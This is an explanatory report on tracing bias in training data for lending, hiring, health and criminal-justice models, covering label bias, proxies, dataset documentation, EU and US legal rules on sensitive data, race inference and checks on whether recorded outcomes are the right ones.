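Jung and colleagues propose a compromise for cases with a clear measure of success. They use every available column to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance of defaulting on a loan, and then adjust for that risk alone. A column affects the adjustment only as far as it predicts the outcome, so a postcode that barely predicts repayment cannot explain away a gap in lending. In 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, they found that police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white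 people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The gaps were substantially larger than when they adjusted for every column in the ordinary way.

The method depends on the outcome being recorded correctly. If branch managers were quicker to record defaults for one group, that group's estimated risk would be too high and refusing its members would look justified. The method also treats a variable as justified if it predicts default, which not everyone accepts. *Fair Enough?* (2023) warns that if any variable that correlates with the outcome is considered legitimate, hardly anything will count as indirect discrimination. Even if a bank can show that a postcode predicts default, it may still have to justify why it does.

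The investigator can add a column to the tracing table that marks whether each field will be held equal or left free to vary. The investigator should fill it in before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to keep adding controls until the gap disappears.

### Data bias profiles

Tracing every column takes time, so it helps to know which faults do the most damage. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares three faults by deliberately adding bias to existing data. It uses seven datasets common in fairness research, five tabular and two of medical images, and divides people into a historically advantaged group and a disadvantaged one.

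The researchers simulated under-representation by deleting 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They simulated label bias by changing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They measured proxies, the inputs that reveal group membership, by training a second model to predict the group from the other inputs. Its score, which they call sAUC, is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

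They left the test data unchanged and measured the true positive rate gap. This is how much more often, among people with a positive label, the model correctly classifies those in the advantaged group. These are the gaps for five of the datasets.

| Dataset and label | No added bias | 80% of group deleted | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | sAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income, by gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
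| NIH: disease on chest X-ray, by gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Crime: low local crime rate, by race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS: no reoffence, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables: employed, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Deleting four-fifths of the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference in any dataset. Deleting the whole group widened the gap significantly in two of the eight comparisons, and flipping a fifth of the positive labels widened it significantly in four. In the Adult data, flipping the labels more than doubled the gap between men and women. The paper concludes that label bias is critical and that people put too much emphasis on under-representation in training data.

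Label bias did the most harm where the proxies were strong, because the model can then lower women's scores without changing men's. When the proxies are weak, it also lowers the scores of similar men, as in the earlier example of employment gaps, so the difference between the groups stays small. Bad labels could still do harm when this difference was small, since in COMPAS and Folktables the model also identified fewer of the advantaged group's true positives.

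The researchers combine three measurements into what they call a data bias profile, partly with developers in mind who must examine their data for bias under the EU's AI Act. One is the difference between the groups' shares of the data, and another is sAUC. The third, separation difference, is meant to detect label bias:

SD = ½ [xAUC(a, d) − xAUC(d, a) + AUC(a) − AUC(d)].

Here, a is the advantaged group and d is the disadvantaged one. AUC(a) is the chance that a model trained on the data scores a random positive case from group a above a random negative case from the same group. In xAUC(a, d), the positive case comes from a and the negative case from d. If bad labels make group d harder to predict, SD should rise.

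In the experiments, each measurement responded mainly to its own kind of bias, although SD barely changed on COMPAS. The profile also helped predict whether a repair would work. Deleting the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness by marital status in Adult, where the profile showed strong proxies, but did almost nothing in Folktables.

### What to check first

On this evidence, an investigator should start with the label, then look at proxies, and only then pay to collect more records from a small group. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short version of the same study, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues advise keeping scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing models instead of training them. This is sensible because a test on a handful of people can't detect much. The full paper also recommends looking for several possible labels and comparing them.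 Counting each group is still worth doing, since it takes only a few minutes.

The evidence for ranking label bias first is reasonably strong, but it comes from simulated bias, which differs from real bias. The researchers removed a fixed proportion of a group, which leaves the remaining members fairly typical. In a bank's files, the missing people may be those whom officers discouraged, and those who remain may be unusual. Deleting rows from a table of incomes is also a milder test than ImageNet's shortage of pictures from India, where a model may have to recognise things it has never seen. The researchers ask readers not to use their results as an excuse for neglecting inclusion.

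The paper's results offer little support for its claim that even weak label bias can make it better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. With a fifth of the positive labels flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation over repeated runs. The exception was marital status in Adult, where leaving the group out had narrowed the gap even without the flipped labels.

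The "unbiased" test data were random samples of the original datasets, so they kept whatever bias those datasets already had. The COMPAS labels, for example, still depend on whom the police arrested. The results therefore show the effect of additional label bias but cannot show how much the original data contained.

Separation difference (SD) also works less well when discrimination is consistent. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, with scores spread evenly in both groups, and approves men above 50 and women above 70. A model given only the score separates approved from refused applicants perfectly within each group. Approved women always outscore refused men, while approved men outscore refused women about 94% of the time. SD comes to about −0.03, which would reassure an investigator looking for label bias against women. The measure detects erratic labels better than it detects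 a consistent double standard, and the paper concedes that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) offers some support from labels that nobody altered for an experiment. It compared existing labels for medical images with more careful, gold-standard ones and found that the existing labels were biased by age. Training a model on them amplified the bias, even when the age groups were balanced. Few banks or employers have a gold standard to compare with, so they need to trace the records.

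### What dataset documentation leaves out

Much of the tracing would be unnecessary if the people who built a dataset had written down what they did. The best-known format for this is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists its contents: why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, processed and labelled it, what it is for, and who distributes and maintains it. The same work also recommends that datasheets explain how the builders filled in missing values. In the loan data, someone may have given applicants with no credit record the average number of late payments. The next user would see an ordinary number and not know that it was a guess, or that many of these applicants were recent immigrants.

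Actual documentation is much less complete. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked what public repositories record about their datasets. Only 8% of the datasets had information about who collected the data and what they were paid, and 19% gave the collection period. None included an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it. One repository had information about missing values for every dataset and another had it for none, which suggests that a repository's forms strongly affect what gets documented. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research attributing poor documentation to a lack of clear purpose and organisational incentives.

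The documentation for most public datasets will not include who recorded the data or when, which are two of the four tracing questions. Even a complete datasheet usually describes the dataset as a whole, whereas the bank's rules for different columns changed in different years. A datasheet is also limited to what its writer knew, and the data team may not know that officers lost their bonus over bad loans, or that one branch kept using the list of risk areas after head office had dropped it. Former loan officers might know, so an investigator should talk to a few of them while they can still be found.

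## Legal duties and access to data on race, sex and other groups

The invented bank's files have no column for race. Its investigator can ask former loan officers how they treated people from the risk areas, but can't compare approval rates between ethnic groups without knowing each applicant's ethnicity. The law affects both whether the bank must look for bias and whether it may collect the information it would need.

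### What the EU requires of training data

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct duty to examine data. Article 10 imposes it on providers of high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a provider as whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds its own scoring model is a provider, but one that only buys and uses a model is a deployer and has no duty under Article 10.

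The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, overlaps heavily with the tracing questions. Providers must have suitable practices covering where the data came from, why personal data were originally collected, how people labelled and cleaned the data, and what the data are assumed to measure. They must also identify gaps, check the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against any they find.

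Article 10 singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If the bank's model refuses most people from one district, the next model's training data will include even fewer good borrowers from there. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble adds that bias can be inherent in datasets, especially historical ones (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Article 10 therefore covers the data and, less firmly, the people who produced them. A provider has to explain how the "repaid" label was assigned, which should reveal the branch managers' habit of giving some customers extra time. But the article doesn't require the provider to test whether those managers treated groups differently. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out that the law doesn't define how to check for bias. The paper's data bias profiles are meant to help fill that gap.

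None of these duties apply yet, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For example, a private bank that launches its model in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design may never have to meet Article 10.

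### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU privacy law generally forbids processing what it calls special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a comparison of men and women needs only an ordinary legal basis. For the special categories, the Omnibus replaced an exception in Article 10 with a broader one, Article 4a. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

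1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The provider limits re-use technically and applies strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
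6. The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may now do the same under the same conditions, but Article 4a does not require them to. The permission already applies, so providers can start before their Article 10 duties take effect.

The conditions are harder to meet than they look. The fourth seems to rule out sending the file to an independent auditor, and under the fifth, a bank that wants to repeat its test in three years may have to collect the data again. There is also no technical standard to follow. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* explained that the standards committee had left out the earlier version of the rule because it was a permission, not a requirement, and because nobody knew how to standardise phrases like "strictly necessary".

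### The federal retreat in the United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 10. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans both intentional discrimination in employment and disparate impact, meaning an unjustified adverse impact, even if unintended. An employer that uses a biased model could be liable on either ground, but has no standing duty to inspect the training data. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, listed "datasets that incorporate historical bias" among the possible sources of unlawful discrimination.

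An executive order of April 2025 then made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for agencies, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Department of Transportation (2026) followed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating disparate-impact claims, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

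A similar change took effect for lenders on 21 July 2026, when the main federal regulation on equal credit began stating that the statute does not recognise disparate-impact claims. The law firm Husch Blackwell says the new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, so lenders' files may omit more of the people whom loan officers discourage. Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute.

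The most far-reaching document is an opinion of 9 June 2026 by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which found the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact unconstitutional. Passages quoted by Religion Clause (2026), a legal blog, treat aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, the two requirements that Duke Power imposed in *Griggs*, as "presumptively job-related". The opinion would also require plaintiffs to show that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than external factors or the employer's other practices. Plaintiffs would then find it very hard to challenge a hiring rule that passes on a gap created by bad schools or earlier employers. In a response summarised by Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders said that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's two bans as compatible.

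The retreat does not change the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the opinion does not bind courts, and workers can still sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) makes this point about the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of those guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. Employers also have a reason to keep measuring gaps between groups apart from disparate impact, because a large gap can help prove intentional discrimination.

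Outsiders will have less data on the race and sex of employers' staff. Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to stop collecting these figures. The agency had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The reporting requirement covered tens of thousands of companies, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

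### State and city rules

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closest to the EU's approach. It required developers of high-risk systems to document how they had examined their data sources for possible bias, and companies using those systems to assess the systems' impact every year. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 amid pressure for a narrower law, so a company should check the text in force before relying on the 2024 version.

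California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how good the test was, though the regulations don't require an audit. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, including data used to develop or customise a tool for them, so evidence should be available if someone later complains.

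New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, by sex and by race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. The auditor does not have to examine where the training labels came from, so the audit could miss prejudice in the recruiters' decisions used to train a tool if the tool's selection rates were similar across groups.

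| Law | Training data | Past human decisions | Model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Provider must examine them for bias | Only as a source of data and labels | Left to other articles |
| US Title VII | No duty to examine them | Open to challenge | Open to challenge |
| US credit regulation since July 2026 | No duty to examine them | Intentional discrimination only | Intentional discrimination only |
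| Colorado, 2024 text | Developer must document checks for bias | Only as a source of data | Yearly assessment |
| California employment rules | Employer must keep them | Open to challenge | Open to challenge |
| New York City audit law | Not covered | Not covered | Yearly audit |

### When nobody recorded the group

The best way to learn people's ethnicity is to ask them. The bank can put the question on a separate form, explain that it is for checking fairness, and keep the answers away from loan officers. It can also survey past applicants. Many won't answer, though, as Bommasani and colleagues found with their hiring data. If rejected applicants are less willing to reply, the approval rate among respondents will be too high, and if this reluctance differs by group, the measured gap in approval rates between groups will be wrong.

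Linking the files to another body's records avoids that problem. The bank could send a statistics office its applicants' identifiers and decisions, and the office could add ethnicity from its own records and return only a table of counts, with very small cells blanked out. The bank would never hold anyone's ethnicity data. Both bodies would need a legal basis, and in the EU the project may be hard to reconcile with the fourth condition of Article 4a.

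US lenders often can do neither, because federal rules have long barred them from asking most applicants for ordinary personal loans about their race. They and their regulators have instead inferred it from surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two census tables. For a person with surname s living in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

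P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σₖ P(k | s) × P(g | k),

where P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, P(g | r) is the share of group r's whole population that lives in the area, and the sum runs over all groups k.

Suppose 50% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% are from other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black people in the country, 1 of every 100,000 white people and 2 of every 100,000 others. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood figure gives 0.50 × 6 = 3.00 for Black people, 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 for white people and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 for others, which add up to 3.55. The probability that the applicant is Black is 3.00/3.55, or about 85%.

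The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a group, which is false where families from one region settle together. It is also based on the general population, which may differ from the people who apply to a particular bank. The method can hardly be used in much of the EU because many national censuses don't record ethnicity. An inferred ethnicity would probably also count as sensitive data there, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that sensitive data includes information that indirectly reveals a protected characteristic.

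### How wrong guesses distort a gap

Suppose the bank had 100 Black and 200 white applicants and approved 55% of the Black applicants and 65% of the white applicants, a true gap of 10 points. The investigator labels each applicant with the more likely race. Of the people labelled Black, 80% are Black, and of those labelled white, 90% are white. If the labelling errors are unrelated to approval, the measured approval rate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 65 = 57% for applicants labelled Black and 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 65 = 64% for those labelled white, a gap of only 7 points.

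But the mistakes are usually related to approval. The method tends to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and they may be richer than other Black applicants. With the same number of mistakes, the approvals might look like this.

| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 42 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 53 of 100 |
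| Labelled white | 13 of 20 | 119 of 180 | 132 of 200 |
| True total | 55 of 100 | 130 of 200 | |

The measured gap is now 66 − 53 = 13 points, which is too large. This error would probably be serious in the invented bank's files from before 2015, because officers refused people by postcode and the method estimates race partly from address.

A common alternative is to skip the labels and count each person fractionally. Everyone in the first row counts as 80% Black and 20% white, and everyone in the second as 10% Black and 90% white. The estimated approval rates are then 55.6% for Black applicants and 64.7% for white applicants, a gap of 9.1 points. This is closer to the true gap but too small. Within each row the bank approved Black applicants slightly less often than white ones, and the fractional count cannot detect that difference because it gives everyone in a row the same probability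 of being Black. It therefore misses unequal treatment of people with similar names and addresses, which an investigator of direct discrimination most wants to find.

An investigator who has to infer race should therefore ask a random sample of applicants, including people the bank refused, for their actual race. A few hundred answers will show how often the guesses are wrong and whether the mistakes are related to approval. New York City's guidance does not allow inferred race or sex in its audits.

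### How many cases a comparison needs

A small file can hide a real gap even when everyone's group is known. Suppose the bank approves 40% of one group and 35% of another. The investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point gap, with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. These choices correspond to the standard values 0.84 and 1.96, and the number needed in each group is

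n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

That makes about 2,940 applications if the groups are equally large. If the group with the lower rate makes up only a tenth of applicants, the total rises to about 8,000, including 800 from that group. Guessing applicants' race raises the total further, because wrong guesses shrink the measured gap. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so shrinking it to 70% of its true size, as in the first example above, roughly doubles that number.

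The bank's rules changed several times between 2012 and 2023, so the investigator will want to test some periods separately, and each of those periods needs 1,470 applications per group. A small branch may never have that many. A result of "no significant difference" from 200 applications is weak evidence that no gap exists, so the investigator should report the range of gaps that the data can't rule out.

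### The dispute over collecting sensitive data

People who want more collection argue that an institution can't find or fix a disparity if it doesn't collect the data that would reveal it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this as a clash between non-discrimination law, which may require information about ethnicity, and data protection law, which restricts it. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, acknowledge the risks of undetected bias. But they wanted the new exception limited to cases where the risk from bias is serious enough (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

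History gives one reason for caution about collecting this data. Dutch population registers recorded religion for ordinary administrative reasons before 1940, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. Even without a hostile government, ethnicity data can leak, or a company can use it for another purpose. The benefit is also uncertain. The privacy association IAPP notes that having the data does not guarantee that anyone can build a non-discriminatory system.

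In the United States, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* raises a different objection, arguing that liability for unequal outcomes pressures employers to discriminate by race to even out their numbers. This objection concerns how employers use the figures, and using race to repair a model does carry legal risk. It is a weaker reason not to measure outcomes by group, because an employer accused of favouring one group would need the same figures to defend itself.

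The privacy objection is stronger, but it applies less to a bank that holds names and addresses. The bank can already use them to guess many customers' ethnicity, and so can anyone who steals the file. Leaving ethnicity out of the file mainly protects customers whose ethnicity would be guessed wrongly. A survey of a few thousand applicants, kept separate from the lending system and deleted after the test, would expose far fewer people than a permanent record of every customer's ethnicity, and would be enough for most of the comparisons an investigator wants to make.

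## Checking whether the recorded outcome is the right one

Once investigators know which group each person belongs to, they can check the label, where an error does the most damage. The check has four steps:

1. Name the outcome that matters, such as how much medical care a patient needs.
2. Name the outcome in the records, such as how much the patient's care cost.
3. Find a second measure of the outcome that matters, for at least a sample of people.
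4. Compare the groups on the second measure among people with the same model score.

Write H for the second measure, with Y, S and A for the label, score and group as before. If the label serves both groups equally well, then

E(H | S = s, A = men) = E(H | S = s, A = women), for every score s.

This is a calibration test with H in place of the label Y, and both versions are worth running. If the groups have the same average Y at each score but different averages of H, the model has learned the label properly and the problem is in the label.

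Companies can easily skip the first step. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why each proxy represents the goal. The warehouse company could compare the managers' ratings with shipping errors on each supervisor's shifts, though it would have this data only for people it hired.

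### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra nurses and appointments. They choose patients partly with commercial prediction tools, which by industry estimates score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used tool and had unusually complete access to its inputs, scores and objective.

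Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to predict total medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. As a second measure, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the medical records.

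At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. But the two groups' costs were about the same at each score, so an auditor who tested calibration against the label, cost, would have passed the tool. In the top 5% of scores, for example, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

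This is because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust or discrimination in dealings with doctors.

Cost would have passed most ordinary checks of a measure's quality, since sicker patients do cost more on average. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) notes that the model would have passed conventional validity tests. Comparing groups at equal scores reveals a problem that a strong overall correlation hides.

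### Two ways to measure the effect on patients

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To estimate how much the bias had lowered that share, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above that cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of how large the disparity was than as a forecast of what a better label would achieve. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the tool was predicting, data that would not be available when a model makes its prediction. It also made swaps in only one direction, so no sick white patient was moved up from below the line. The figure is often misread as the result of a better label. Ragnedda and Ruiu, for example, write that replacing cost with a closer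 measure of need would have produced it.

In a separate test of better labels, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients. These are the results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
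| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, while the models' performance on the other measures differed much less. The best label depends on the programme's purpose. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies has good reason to predict avoidable cost, and a model trained on that label also selects more Black patients than one trained on total cost.

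Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores.

### What has changed since 2019

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Chronic conditions were both part of the new approach and used to judge it, so blood tests would have been a more independent check. The paper describes the new label as a first step, to be improved in a later version.

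In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro was the tool in question, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The company replied that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". The researchers also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

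Others have since tried to automate the choice of label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on data from the same case, using only 1,024 patients, half of them Black. The paper reports that the tool could identify the least biased of three candidate outcomes, though people still had to think of the candidates and collect the data on them.

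### Arrests in place of crimes

Court risk tools such as COMPAS predict rearrest, but a judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime. Police tend to arrest members of racial minorities more readily for drug and traffic offences, so researchers often test these tools on arrests for violence, which they consider less biased.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked this assumption against police records of violent incidents, including those that led to no arrest. They used about 3.5 million incidents from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender recorded as Black or white. Within a state, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested a larger share of the white offenders.

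The main reason was that arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or that Black residents with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less.

In a hypothetical case where 40% of each group commit another robbery, and police arrest half of the white robbers and 40% of the Black robbers, a model well calibrated to arrests would give average risk scores of 20% for white defendants and 16% for Black defendants. The scores would understate both groups' risk of committing another robbery, but more so for Black defendants. Biased drug arrests would tend to raise Black defendants' scores relative to white defendants', so no single correction for "arrest bias" can be right for both kinds of crime.

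Fogliato and colleagues found that even within violent crime, the estimated effect of race changed direction depending on which incidents they included. They cite an earlier study in which incidents with Black offenders were less likely to end in arrest, but when Black and white people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Differences between types of crime also matter. For example, a tool trained on arrests could severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

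This study covers only the first three steps of the procedure. The incident records do not identify offenders, so nobody can assign them risk scores and compare reoffending at equal scores. The records also omit unreported crimes.

### X-ray grades and patients' pain

Doctors grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, and these grades influence who gets surgery. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade might not reflect all the damage that causes pain.

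*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) used patients' own reports of pain as the second measure. Its data came from 4,172 people, whose knees the study recorded repeatedly. Black patients had severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall, and their pain averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the reported pain in each knee from its X-ray. They used 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*.

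Adjusting for the standard grade reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, according to slides on the National Academies website. Adjusting for the network's measure of severity reduced it by 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The network's measure also explained more of the income and education gaps in pain.

Because the network predicts pain from the image, the extra pain it predicts must correspond to something visible there. This is good evidence that the standard grade misses some causes of pain, although more than half of the gap remains unexplained. Anyone copying the method should check that the network's scores track pain among patients of the same race, because a network that could infer race from an X-ray might shrink the gap without finding any damage.

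Among patients in severe pain, using the network's measure would double the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery, according to an estimate in the slides. The slides also show that such studies are rare because X-rays linked to patients' reports of pain are much harder to find than X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, which every hospital has in its archive.

### When to drop an input

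A developer who has to keep a biased label can sometimes reduce the harm by removing an input. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 people who commit four offences a year and 100 who commit one. Each year, the police arrest 90 of the frequent offenders and 60 of the others in the heavily policed neighbourhood, but only 30 of the frequent offenders and 10 of the others in the lightly policed one. A court wants to assess people who were arrested last year.

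| People with an arrest last year | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 150 | 40 |
| Frequent offenders | 90 (60%) | 30 (75%) |
| Average offences next year | 2.8 | 3.25 |
| Arrested again next year | 78% | 25% |

People from the heavily policed neighbourhood commit fewer offences on average, because it takes less crime to get arrested there. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will still give them a 78% chance of arrest and the others 25%. If the model doesn't use neighbourhood, it gives everyone 67%. Its arrest predictions are then less accurate, but it no longer ranks the group that commits fewer offences as the higher risk.

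Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, turn this into a rule. Write Z for the doubtful input, X for the other inputs, and H now for the true outcome itself. The developer should drop Z if

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(H, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

An input Z can rise with the label but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse, among people who are alike on the other inputs. In that case, dropping Z reduces the average squared error of the model's predictions against the true outcome. The proof assumes that a change in Z shifts the prediction by the same amount regardless of the other inputs.

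Their theorem also implies, more broadly, that when the label and the true outcome are on the same scale, dropping Z helps whenever Z's effect on the outcome is less than half its effect on the label. For example, if living in a heavily policed area adds 20 points to the chance of rearrest for people with the same record, keeping that input helps only if living there adds more than 10 points to the chance of reoffending. If the label's errors are purely random, more inputs generally help.

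The developer can calculate the first covariance from the files but not the second, because H is missing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a small sample or trying a range of assumptions. They tried a range of assumptions on 25,918 felony cases from one US county, using real rearrests and simulated reoffending. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of reoffending when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. Including it was better when they assumed that these people were more likely to reoffend, by a large enough margin.

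They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the health-cost data, which includes a measure of need. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs, including past spending, race, sex and age, and the other used only the 128 inputs on current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. Part of this gain may come from removing race, which the commercial tool never used, so the result does not show how much that tool would have improved. If the doubtful input is free text, a developer can also replace it with scores on a fixed rubric.

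### Automated searches for wrong labels

If only some labels are wrong, a program can help find them. One method, confident learning, trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags cases where the model confidently disagrees with the record. Another uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's mistakes. For a training example j and a test example k, the influence is

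−∇L(k)ᵀ M⁻¹ ∇L(j),

where L is the model's loss (a measure of its error on an example), ∇L is the slope of that loss with respect to the model's parameters, and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The result estimates how the loss on k would change if training gave slightly more weight to j. A positive number means that j made the prediction for k worse. Averaging over all the test examples that the model got wrong gives each training example a score, and wrong labels should have high ones.

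Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tried this on handwritten fours and nines. They relabelled a random 20% of the nines, about 1,190 images, as fours and trained a small network on the result. At one cut-off, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. A person checking the flagged images would find roughly 1,070 real errors and 40 false alarms.

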